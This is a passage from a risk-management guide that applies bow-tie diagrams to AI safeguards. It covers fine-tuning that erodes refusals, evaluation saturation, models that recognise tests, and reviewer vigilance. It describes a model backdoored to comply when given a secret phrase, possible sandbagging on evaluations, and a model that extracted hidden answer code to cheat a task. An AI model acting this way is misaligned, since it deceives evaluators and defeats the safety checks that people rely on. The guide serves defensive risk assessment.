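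The test also needs enough requests about the hazard on the diagram. Qi and colleagues found that training on harmless data consistently weakened refusals more in some categories, including malware and fraud, than in others. A developer worried about cyberattacks could miss a serious loss of refusals if it looked only at the average over all categories.

Reading the model's internal activity could reduce the work of re-testing because it requires no generated answers. The drift that Cao and colleagues measured in this activity just before the answer ranks a model's fine-tuned versions fairly well by how much refusal they have lost. But the same reading can correspond to different losses of refusal in different models. One model kept more of the original separation than any other although its compliance had risen by 11 to 20 points, while another kept much less after a rise of 8 points or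 less. The method can help a developer decide which fine-tuning jobs to examine more closely, but it cannot replace the refusal test.

A malicious customer can prepare for the re-test. Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a secret phrase. Without the phrase, 4.2 per cent of its answers received the worst score, not far from the original model's 1.8 per cent, but with the phrase 63.3 per cent did. A tester who doesn't know the phrase would probably pass this model.

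The developer can also change the training so that the model keeps more of its refusals. The simplest way is to mix refusals into the customer's data. When Qi and colleagues added 100 refusals to 100 harmful examples, the share of worst-scoring answers fell from 91.8 to 23.0 per cent. With the Alpaca dataset, even 1,000 added refusals lowered the share only from 31.8 to 22.1 per cent, which was still four times the level before fine-tuning.

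*RefusalGuard* describes a more ambitious method that is meant to preserve the internal structure behind refusal while the model learns its new task. Two small models fine-tuned this way on mathematics data stayed much safer than they did under standard fine-tuning, and they still did well at mathematics. Such methods suit a fine-tuning service, where the developer chooses how to train, but someone who has downloaded the weights can fine-tune the model without these protections.

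### Controls for open weights

Developers of open-weight models need protection that survives further training by others. Tamper-resistant training tries to build this protection into the parameters, but its record so far is poor. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reviewed earlier methods and concluded that attackers could consistently undo them within several hundred training steps or fewer, where a step is one small adjustment of the parameters.

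Circuit breaking, one of the strongest methods tested, scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous topics. It suppressed dangerous biology knowledge well at first, but quickly became ineffective after further training on ordinary text unrelated to biology. This kind of tamper resistance might slow a casual user, but a team should not rely on it against anyone who can fine-tune the model.

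#### Removing dangerous material from the training data

Another approach is to keep the model from learning the dangerous material. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on all the data and some on data filtered to remove documents related to biological threats. Their stricter filter removed about 8 per cent of the documents in the main training stage. The models trained on filtered data did about as well as the others on general tests but much worse on questions about dangerous biology.

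O'Brien and colleagues trained the filtered models for 10,000 steps on some 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of the kind of text that had been filtered out, and the models still resisted learning the missing knowledge. The models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as the earlier methods had. Harmless fine-tuning did not bring the knowledge back either.

The protection fails if the user supplies the information. The filtered models did well when a question came with a passage that contained the answer. Circuit breaking helped against this attack, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. O'Brien and colleagues point out that an attacker who can find the right passage may need the model less. But an agent that can search the web might find the passage by itself.

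Limited cuts to training data may achieve very little. For gpt-oss, OpenAI filtered out some hazardous material and roughly halved several biology data sets. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, which had similar general ability but whose biology data had not been reduced in the same way, and found no clear difference in biology.

Hacking ability looks harder to remove than biological knowledge. Moonshot tried to remove it from Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to Kimi K3. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained without the removal solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks, the released version 81 per cent, and Kimi K3 33.3 per cent (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The removal therefore undid about a sixth of the gain over Kimi K3.

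Two things probably explain the modest result. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, so the removal could not affect what the older model had already learned. Moonshot also removed security-related data but kept general coding tasks, according to Maier's (2026) summary of the company's account, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Exploiting a flaw relies heavily on ordinary programming skill, which no developer of a coding model wants to remove. The Frontier Model Forum warns more generally that dangerous abilities can emerge from combinations of harmless data.

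Both Kimi K3.1 Pro scores were also measured on models as Moonshot trained them, so they don't show how much of the missing 9.5 points an attacker could restore by fine-tuning.

Data removal reduces what an attacker gains once refusals are gone, but it does not help keep them in place. How to show it on the diagram depends on how much help the model can still give. If data removal left the model unable to give enough help for the attacks the team is considering, it would be a passive barrier, like the bund around a tank. If it only makes the model somewhat less capable, the team should record a smaller hazard and draw no barrier. A model that solves 81 per cent of real exploit tasks belongs in the second group.

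#### Testing a deliberately fine-tuned version

A developer can also attack its own model before release. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) argues that a rigorous assessment of an open-weight release should cover the ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model. Such testing is an escalation control on B4. It addresses the possibility that an evaluation understates the danger because the test model refuses to answer.

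One of the biology tests used by Wallace and colleagues shows how large that error can be. The released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused the questions, so an evaluator who tested only that version would have recorded no ability. After the researchers trained away the refusals and added biology training, the model scored above the human experts.

Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but not enough to build such a model from scratch. They trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology and another in cybersecurity. The biology version scored below OpenAI's closed model o3 on all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests, and about level with it on tests run with an outside group. The cybersecurity version hardly improved and stayed below o3. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that neither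 version had reached "High" capability, the level at which a model could significantly increase existing risks of severe harm. OpenAI released the model.

The original gpt-oss never refused the cybersecurity tests, so removing refusals could not raise its scores. The tests were hacking exercises of the kind that students and professionals do legitimately. B1 provided no protection against requests like these even before fine-tuning, so it would be wrong for a diagram to show fine-tuning as the cause of the exposure.

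This kind of test underestimates the risk if real attackers do better than the developer did. Wallace and colleagues list several reasons they might: the training sets were small, the tools were simple, and nobody tried adding back the biology data that had been filtered out. Attackers can also keep improving their methods for as long as the weights are in circulation, but the developer has only one chance to decide whether to release them.

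Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that comparing a model with those already available can understate the danger, because a series of releases may add a lot even if each one adds only a little. The reassuring cybersecurity result is also from 2025, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's score shows how much hacking ability an open-weight model can now have. A developer should therefore repeat the exercise for each new model rather than cite an old result.

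### The entry for the running example

The developer in the running example keeps its weights private. If it still lets customers fine-tune the model, the team can make its earlier entry on B1 more specific: "A customer's fine-tuning weakens the refusals, because the developer does not test each fine-tuned model before the customer can use it."

"Weakens" is more accurate than "removes" because most accidental losses of refusals are partial. The entry specifies "each finished model" so that nobody can approve a data set once and rely on that approval afterwards. It covers both careless and malicious customers because the same gap lets both put their models into service.

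| Escalation control on B1 | What it protects against | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal test on every finished model, with no access until it passes | Accidental loss and crude misuse | The customer has hidden the loss behind a secret phrase |
| Screening of customers and their training data | Openly harmful data | The data looks harmless, or is |
| Training that preserves refusals | Accidental loss, and some deliberate loss | It reduces the loss without preventing it |

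The refusal test comes first because it directly addresses the stated reason. It needs an owner who can withhold a model from a paying customer, and a pass mark set before the results come in.

B2 and B3 are not in the table because they are barriers in their own right. The team should confirm that both cover fine-tuned models as well as the original. A customer with a secret phrase could get past all three controls and would then face only the classifier and the reviewers.

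## Capability growth that outruns evaluations

The developer in the running example relies on B4, its pre-release evaluation, to catch a model that has outgrown the other safeguards. B4 can fail even when staff run every test properly and managers respect the results, because the tests may be unable to detect the danger, or a result that was accurate when recorded may no longer hold.

Models now improve so fast that they routinely outgrow the tests used to evaluate them. ARC-AGI-3 tests reasoning in unfamiliar puzzle environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and frontier models scored under 1 per cent. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent on the standard set-up and 100 per cent on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. The test measures reasoning,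 not danger, so a perfect score doesn't mean a model can break into a company network. But a developer whose dangerous-capability tests date from the spring should check whether they are still hard enough.

### Tests that become too easy

Many dangerous-capability tests can only rule danger out. Suppose a test has 40 hacking exercises, all easier than a real attack. A model that fails most of them probably can't carry out the attack. A high score doesn't prove that the model is dangerous, but it means the test can no longer rule danger out. Once every new model solves 38 or more, the test is saturated and can't distinguish a slightly better model from a far better one.

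Saturated tests hid a large difference between OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. According to the research group Epoch AI, scores were close to the maximum on many of the cybersecurity benchmarks first used to compare the two. Only newer, harder benchmarks made it clear that the April version of Mythos Preview was much better at developing exploits.

Anthropic has reported the same problem in a dangerous-capability test. Its *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model, with looser safeguards in Mythos. The test measured how well the model could run online influence campaigns. A version without safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its second tier of harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and its targets were simulated people. The test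 could therefore no longer rule out that tier.

Anthropic's conclusions about biology have also become less certain. It judged that Mythos 5, released in June 2026, did not reach the company's threshold for helping to create novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models".

Outside testers run into the same limit. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper bound on the model's abilities. METR (2026) reported in its June summary that the tasks could not provide this bound and that it would need to develop more hard tasks.

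Capability estimates become imprecise before a test saturates completely. METR measures a task by how long a skilled person needs to complete it, and rates a model by the length of task it completes about half the time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 per cent range of 5.3 to 66 hours. If a developer had set a danger threshold at 40 hours, this result could not have shown whether the model had crossed it.

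Writing harder tests is the obvious remedy, but it is slow. In January 2026 METR enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31. This narrowed its estimates. For Opus 4.5, the upper limit fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate (METR, 2026). However, METR had measured how long people take for only 5 of the 31 long tasks.

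METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in November, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues still concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that model abilities are getting harder to measure. Models are not yet much help in designing new evaluations. METR asked some models to try, and its staff judged none of the resulting evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review.

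### Results that go out of date

After a developer releases a model, people keep finding ways to get more out of it, such as better prompts, new tools and agent set-ups in which it can work for hours and correct its own mistakes. An evaluation records only what the testers achieved with the methods they had. Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores differ by almost 30 points because of the set-up. If a developer tested a model with the weaker of two such set-ups and attackers later built the stronger one, the test result would understate the danger.

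The test set-up can also affect how often a model cheats. METR detected more cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated on the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR (2026) found that the measurement depended heavily on how it detected and treated such attempts, and believes that the prompts influence how often they happen. A test record should therefore include the prompts, the tools and the rule for scoring cheating, or readers can't tell whether a later change in the score came from the model.

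Some results are already out of date when published, because developers keep training a model after testers first see it. Epoch AI traces part of the confusion about Mythos Preview to benchmark results for an earlier version, which really was close to GPT-5.5. METR made its observations on Claude Mythos 5.2 on 23 September 2026, but they were published 47 days later, when Anthropic released the model. By then METR (2026) had finished a broader assessment based on much more internal information, and it referred readers to that assessment instead.

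A developer that tests once a year would miss several models. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) appeared ten weeks after the release of version 5.1.

### Calculating how much a result has aged

A team that knows how fast an ability is growing can estimate how quickly an evaluation result for it will lose its value. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured this growth for one part of AI research, the skill of choosing experiments and interpreting them. They gave models eight open-ended research problems. The model under test designed the experiments, and a separate coding model, the same in every run, carried them out.

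Jaffe and Sherburn then compared the computing time each model needed to reach a given score with the time the best human expert on that problem needed. A model that needs 10 hours where the expert needed 20 has a multiplier of 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3. Among frontier models, the multiplier has doubled about every 3.0 months since December 2025.

A quantity that doubles every three months doubles twice in six months, so it ends up four times as large. The general formula is:

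growth since the test = 2^(age of the test ÷ doubling time)

How much a six-month-old assessment still shows depends on how much margin it found and how fast capabilities have grown since. Suppose the developer tested its best model in June and found that its hacking ability, on some suitable scale, was a tenth of what the safeguards could handle. If that ability doubled every three months, a new model in December would be at about four tenths of the limit, and the June result would still be some reason to think the safeguards adequate. If the June model had instead been at a third of the limit, the December model would be a third above it, and the June result would give no support for releasing the December model.

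The calculation compares successive models, because *TasteVal* measures the trend across release dates. It does not measure how much more dangerous the June model itself has become. That depends on improvements in tools and prompts, which may be faster or slower than that trend.

The answer also changes a great deal with the doubling time. The table uses four values from *TasteVal*.

| Doubling time | Where it comes from | Growth after 3 months | After 6 months | After 12 months |
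|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 months | Low end of the 95 per cent range | 3.4 times | 11.5 times | 133 times |
| 3.0 months | Central estimate | 2 times | 4 times | 16 times |
| 5.0 months | High end of the range | 1.5 times | 2.3 times | 5.3 times |
| 14.6 months | Final scores, ignoring computing time | 1.2 times | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |

With the shortest doubling time, even the model at a tenth of the limit in June would have a successor above the limit by December. The bottom row comes from the same experiments but measures only how good a model's final result was, not how quickly the model got there. On that measure, growth has not sped up. The team has to decide which kind of improvement would matter to an attacker.

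The formula assumes steady growth, but the growth rate can change. Before December 2025, the multiplier in *TasteVal* doubled every 14 months. A team that relied on that rate would have expected growth of about a third over the next six months, whereas the newer trend implies a fourfold rise. Jaffe and Sherburn also caution that the doubling time depends on the tasks, the computing budget, the coding model and the skill of the experts.

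Time-horizon estimates for the strongest models are especially sensitive to the choice of tasks. METR (2026) noted in March that its estimate for Opus 4.6 fell by 40 per cent when it left out the publicly available tasks, while its estimates for other models stayed about the same. A doubling time based on a few recent models could change considerably for a similar reason.

The formula also does not apply to most benchmark scores, because they have a maximum. A score of 60 per cent, for example, can't double. *TasteVal* also gives no evidence that hacking ability grows at the same rate as skill in choosing experiments. The team needs a doubling time for its own hazard, taken from a test that has not saturated.

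Benchmark trends may also exaggerate progress in real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from METR's task lengths with figures OpenAI and Google published about AI use inside their companies. For tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Between June and October, OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly than the extrapolations implied.

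This is a good reason to doubt forecasts about research, where much of the work is messy and hard to score. It applies less to cyberattacks, because a computer can check whether an exploit works, and AI has improved most on tasks that can be checked this way. Underestimating growth is also the more dangerous mistake, since a developer may then release a model its safeguards can't handle, whereas overestimating it leads the developer to run a test earlier than necessary.

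### Models that recognise a test

Evaluators want to know how a model would behave with real users, but models can often tell a test from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked which kind each one was. Each model's score was how often it would rank a random test as more test-like than a random real session, so guessing would give 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models each did better than their predecessors.

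A model that recognises a test might deliberately do badly on it, which researchers call sandbagging. A dangerous model would then pass B4. *EvalDetectBench* measures only whether models can recognise tests when asked, so it doesn't show how often they act on that recognition.

Some evidence on that comes from Anthropic's audits of how Claude Mythos 5.2 behaves in staged situations. Investigators used tools that read the model's internal activity, and a judge model scored what they found. In 43 per cent of the transcripts, the activity linked the model's recognition of a test to a concrete choice it made, compared with between 32 and 36 per cent for three earlier models.

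In the LessWrong forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this recognition changed the model's behaviour. The direction of the change matters because a model that behaves better when it suspects a test will look safer than it is, while one that takes more risks because it thinks nothing is real will look less safe than it is. The audits also concern behaviour, so the 43 per cent is not an estimate of sandbagging on dangerous-capability tests.

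Other findings suggest a smaller effect. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested. But a model can recognise a test without saying so. Anthropic found no sandbagging when it monitored its internal use of Mythos 5.1, but the model was among the best Anthropic had tested at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. Anthropic takes this control as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

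*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* also describes a possible countermeasure. Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved during tests as it did with real users. This method requires access to the model's internals, which outside evaluators rarely have. The paper also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. That was the right decision, because a clean result would have been very weak evidence of alignment.

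### Safeguards kept for a stronger model

B4 must establish how capable the new model is and whether the safeguards are adequate for it. A developer that focuses on the model may keep the old safeguards by default. The escalation factor on B4 is the practice that allows this, such as approving a release based on safeguard tests from the previous model.

Trained-in refusal (B1) needs new tests for each model because each goes through its own training. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models did.

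A separate classifier (B2) can lose inherent strength as the model becomes more capable, even if the classifier and its error rate stay the same. If it misses one harmful request in a hundred, it will still miss about as many as before, but each answer it lets through may be much more useful to an attacker.

A developer can have good reason to keep the same safeguards when it releases a new model. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5 because it judged, with some uncertainty, that the new model was still below the threshold for novel weapons. The case for keeping them depends on that judgement, which Anthropic had already found less clear for Mythos 5.

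Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 had the strongest hacking abilities of any models Anthropic had released, so it gave Fable's cybersecurity classifiers a wider safety margin and accepted that they would block some harmless requests. It also relaxed one restriction so that all users could have the model look for vulnerabilities in source code. A bow-tie diagram that labels the barrier only as "classifier" would look the same before and after these changes, so the team should record which version of the safeguard it tested and on which model.

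### Controls on B4

For the running example, the team could write the entries like this:

| Escalation factor on B4 | Escalation control |
|---|---|
| The evaluation cannot rule out a dangerous model, because new models solve nearly all its tasks | Harder tasks, prepared before scores reach the ceiling |
| The result understates the model's ability, because attackers have better tools than the testers had | An expiry date, and a new test when a better set-up appears |
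| The model underperforms, because it recognises the test | Evaluators who can examine its internal activity |
| Staff approve a stronger model with old safeguards, because the procedure accepts tests from its predecessor | Safeguard tests on every release candidate |

#### When to test again

A fixed schedule is a poor way to time risk assessments when models improve at an uneven pace. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months and adds an analysis when it releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than those already covered. For a model it uses only internally, it allows itself 30 days to add the analysis after finding that the model poses significantly greater risks.

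The triggers are sensible, but Anthropic decides what counts as significant. A numerical threshold would be easier to audit. For example, the developer could repeat the full evaluation whenever a quick test of hacking ability shows a 50% gain since the last full evaluation. Developers should also keep evaluating on a fixed schedule, because a saturated test can't show further gains and so would never set off the trigger.

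#### How large a margin to leave

The developer also needs time to respond, so it should act before a model reaches the limit of its safeguards. The same formula gives a rough estimate of how early. If the developer tests every three months and needs another month to strengthen its safeguards, and hacking ability doubles every three months, ability could grow by a factor of 2^(4/3), or about 2.5, before the stronger safeguards are ready. The developer should therefore act once a model reaches 40 per cent of the limit. If attackers could get 50 per cent more ability out of the model with better tools, the figure falls to about 26 per cent.

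The drawback of wide margins is that they restrict models that may be harmless. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, it deliberately set the safeguards to trigger too often. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says that they trigger in less than 5 per cent of sessions on average, and that a weaker model then answers. A false alarm therefore inconveniences the user less than a refusal would.

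#### Forecasts before training

If a developer forecasts a model's abilities before training it, staff can prepare harder tests and stronger safeguards while the training runs. But the forecast may well be wrong. In January 2026, the best model succeeded about half the time on software tasks that take a person about five hours. Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that month that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Within two months, Opus 4.6 had reached an estimated 12 hours, and Cotra called the forecast much too conservative.

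A written forecast is still useful because it helps the team notice when a model's capabilities differ from what they expected. If a model far exceeds its forecast, that is a reason to test the next one sooner.

#### Outside evaluators

Outside evaluators can find mistakes that a developer has missed, but "externally tested" can mean very different amounts of work. For Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had ten business days of access and used five tasks. It did not set out to check whether the model complied with any of Anthropic's thresholds. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee, and ran only a few tests of its own. A team should not record either assessment as an independent pass on B4.

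OpenAI gave METR deeper access to GPT-5.6 Sol, including its raw reasoning and a version without the usual safeguards. Both help an evaluator see what the model could do if it tried. Access to the model's internal activity would also help evaluators deal with models that recognize when they are being tested. According to a summary published alongside Apollo Research's *A Loss of Control Threat Map for AI Research and Development* (2026), evaluators need this access for that reason.

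#### Treating an expired result as no data

Each result on B4 should have an expiry date and a list of events that make it expire sooner, such as a new version of the model or a published set-up that raises the model's scores. Once a result expires, the team should replace it with "no data", because an old pass, like the stuck gauge on Tank 912, may no longer reflect the current state.

Missing data or an inconclusive result from a saturated test should hold up a release just as an unfinished evaluation does. This control only works if the people who want to launch the model cannot extend the expiry date themselves.

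### Safety arguments in place of fixed tests

If tests go out of date so quickly, a developer might do better to replace fixed tests with a broad argument that its model is safe. Anthropic has moved in this direction, partly because of competition. Its policy states that AI is developing too rapidly to specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. The policy instead recommends that developers use whatever evidence is available to make a "strong argument" that their safeguards contain the risk.

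Such an argument can use evidence that no single test provides. The 38 tasks could not set an upper bound on Mythos 5's capabilities, so a rule that depended on them alone would have left METR with no conclusion. METR still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, because it sometimes misread nuanced instructions and made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on. Its progress also looked roughly in line with earlier trends.

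The disadvantage is that an argument is much harder for other people to check than a test score. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment, and would like third parties to judge the arguments.

That is difficult even for a third party with unusually good access, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and readers cannot work through it themselves.

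In its policy, Anthropic promises a full outside review of a report only if the report both covers a model past the company's threshold for automated research and has redactions that would prevent a reader from judging its conclusions. The reviewers would see a nearly complete version of the report and publish their comments.

A broad argument can also make B4 impossible to audit, because an auditor cannot measure a claim like "the overall risk remains low". A developer that prefers a broad argument can keep B4 auditable by listing the specific claims the argument depends on, with a test and an expiry date for each. One such claim might be that the model cannot build a working exploit against a defended company network, which an auditor can check if the test is hard enough and recent enough.

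## Reliance on staff vigilance

B3, the review of flagged accounts, works only if a reviewer notices the malicious user and suspends the account in time. Other barriers also depend on somebody noticing a problem and acting on it. For B4, a manager has to recognise a worrying test result and hold back the release. Many coding agents rely on their users in the same way, by asking them to approve risky commands.

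Research on radar operators, radiologists and programmers suggests four reasons why staff vigilance fails: people's attention falls over a long watch, they miss rare targets, they trust automated advice too much, and their skills fade without use.

### Why people miss what they are looking for

In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth began investigating why British airmen were missing German submarines on their radar, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*. He later had people watch or listen for occasional brief signals in a laboratory, and they detected fewer of them after the first half hour. Klein and Feltmate (2025) report in *The vigilance decrement* that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or eliminated the decline, but urging people to pay special attention had no effect. In another experiment, 30-second pauses every five minutes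 made the decline much smaller.

Psychologists still disagree about what changes during a long watch. Observers may get worse at telling a signal from the background, want stronger evidence before they report one, or simply stop looking. The remedy depends on the cause. A reviewer who sees a suspicious account but no longer thinks it worth reporting needs a clear rule, while one whose mind has wandered needs a break. The decline may be smaller in B3 than in Mackworth's laboratory, where the signals were brief. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that medical images stay in view until the reader moves on, and the same is true of a flagged account.

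People also miss a target more often when it is rare. In a search task run by Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers missed 7 per cent of targets when half of the trials contained one and 30 per cent when only 1 per cent did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Trained radiologists and airport screeners are susceptible too, as Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) note in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. After an experiment with 60 people, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attributed most such misses to mind wandering in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, so the first two effects may partly be the same.

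Automated advice can make even an expert's judgement worse. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced readers, and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among the most experienced. The researchers made 12 of the 40 test suggestions wrong, a far higher error rate than real software would have, so the experiment shows that wrong suggestions can mislead radiologists but not how often this happens in a clinic.

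A missing warning can also mislead people. In a small study of ten readers, median sensitivity for cancers the AI had missed was 71 per cent without the AI's prompts and 39 per cent with them. A low risk score might mislead a reviewer in B3 in the same way.

People who supervise coding agents have similar trouble. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people programming tasks in which an agent sometimes wrote code with a defect that the visible checks did not catch. Participants fixed 28 of 71 such defects. In 79 per cent of the failures with a confidence rating, they put their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

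Users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, accepted 93 per cent of its permission requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026), and 97 per cent according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate does not by itself show carelessness. An experiment with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6 per cent of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 per cent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

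The testers had less to lose in a test environment than they would on their own projects. Anthropic also used the results to argue for replacing manual approval with an automated check. But even if people are several times more careful with their own work, they would still approve many dangerous commands.

Skills can fade when a machine takes over routine work. In what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described as one of the "ironies of automation", people who only supervise a system lose the experience they need to step in when it fails. Budzyń and colleagues found a possible example in four Polish centres that introduced AI to help doctors spot growths during colonoscopies (*The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, summarised in Zhou 2025, *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*). The doctors found at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancerous) or cancer in 28.4 per cent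 of 795 examinations in the three months before the AI arrived, and in 22.4 per cent of 648 examinations done without it in the three months after.

The 95 per cent range for this fall of 6 percentage points runs from 1.6 to 10.5. All 19 doctors were experienced, but the patients in the two periods differed somewhat, and Zhou points out that the study did not report how long the doctors spent withdrawing the instrument, which can affect how much they find. The result is an early warning and needs confirmation. Reviewers in B3 could lose skill in a similar way if they only see accounts that a classifier has picked out.

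### What happens when traffic doubles

B3 can weaken even if the reviewers and the classifier stay the same. Suppose users have a million conversations a day with the model, and 10 of those conversations are seriously harmful. The classifier flags 9 of the 10, and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the other 999,990. Reviewers therefore receive about 1,009 flags a day, of which 0.9 per cent are real. Ten reviewers can handle these at about 100 each. The table shows the effect of doubling traffic without adding staff.

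| | Before | After traffic doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations a day | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Seriously harmful conversations | 10 | 20 |
| Real flags | 9 | 18 |
| False flags | about 1,000 | about 2,000 |
| Flags for each of ten reviewers | 101 | 202 |
| Time per flag in an eight-hour shift | 4.8 minutes | 2.4 minutes |

If the reviewers keep to their old pace, they will leave half of each day's flags unread, including about nine real ones. By the end of the second week, a new flag will wait about ten working days if they work through the queue in order, and an attacker may have all the help they need before anyone reads it.

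If the reviewers speed up instead, they have half as long for each flag. Dissanayake's participants spent 10.8 minutes on average on tasks where they recognised the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Time may not fully explain why they missed defects, since people who suspect a problem also look for longer, but halving the review time is unlikely to help.

The rarity of real cases makes this worse. Each reviewer sees about one real case a day among 100 false ones, close to the 1 per cent at which Wolfe's volunteers missed 30 per cent of targets. If reviewers missed 30 per cent of the real cases they read, B3 would catch about 6 of the 10 harmful conversations before traffic doubled and about 6 of 20 afterwards, with half of the flags unread. Reading a conversation differs from searching an image, so a developer would need to measure its own reviewers' miss rate.

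A harmful conversation that the classifier misses never enters the review queue. Reviewers who read a random sample of 1,000 unflagged conversations a day would find one of these about every 1,000 days. Flags based on an account's pattern of use are a more practical second source of cases.

### A bow-tie for the failure of B3

The usual diagram has room for only a few words about why reviewers fail. Manton and colleagues therefore propose a separate, more detailed diagram for a barrier that depends on people. They call the ordinary bow-tie Level 0 and the detailed one Level −1.

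In the Level −1 diagram, failure of the barrier becomes the new top event, and the original top event takes the place of the hazard. The escalation factor from Level 0 becomes the threat. Its escalation controls move onto the line between the threat and the new top event, but they are still controls rather than barriers. The team can then add escalation factors to each control.

For the petrol tank, the new top event is the failure of the alarm-and-operator barrier, and the threat is that operators do not respond properly to the alarm. An easily identified alarm helps little if dozens sound at once, so the plant can review which alarms it needs. Supervisors can be too busy to keep operators alert to their role, so the plant has to plan the supervisors' workload and check their work. A Level −2 diagram could trace the causes further, though Manton and colleagues expect diminishing returns.

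They advise against a single generic bow-tie with "human error" as its top event. The consequences of an error depend on the job, and a general diagram is not linked to any particular accident.

For B3, the new top event is that reviewers do not suspend a malicious account before the attacker has enough help. Its main lines might look like this:

| Threat to B3 | Escalation control | What could weaken the control | Further control |
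|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers clear accounts after reading one session, because the queue is too long for a shift | A cap on cases per reviewer, with extra staff above it | Traffic grows faster than the developer can hire | Hiring based on forecast traffic, and automated triage |
| Reviewers lose attention, because they read flags for hours without a change | Breaks and rotation to other work | Supervisors cancel breaks when the queue is long | A review tool that pauses automatically |
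| Reviewers overlook a real case, because fewer than one flag in 100 is real | Planted test cases | The test cases cover only old kinds of misuse | New test cases after every incident |
| Reviewers accept a low risk score, because they see it before the evidence | Reviewers record their own view first | Supervisors drop this step when the queue is long | A tool that hides the score until the reviewer has answered |
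| Reviewers do not recognise unflagged misuse, because they never practise finding it | Regular practice on unlabelled cases | Supervisors cancel practice when the queue is long | Practice time included in staffing plans |

A long queue causes the first threat and could also defeat three of the five controls. A developer that can make only one improvement should therefore start with the balance between the number of flags and the number of staff.

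### Planted test cases

Airports already use planted tests. Threat Image Projection software adds a picture of a gun or explosive to the X-ray of a real bag, and when the screener spots it, the system immediately reveals that it was a test. A screener whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take further training.

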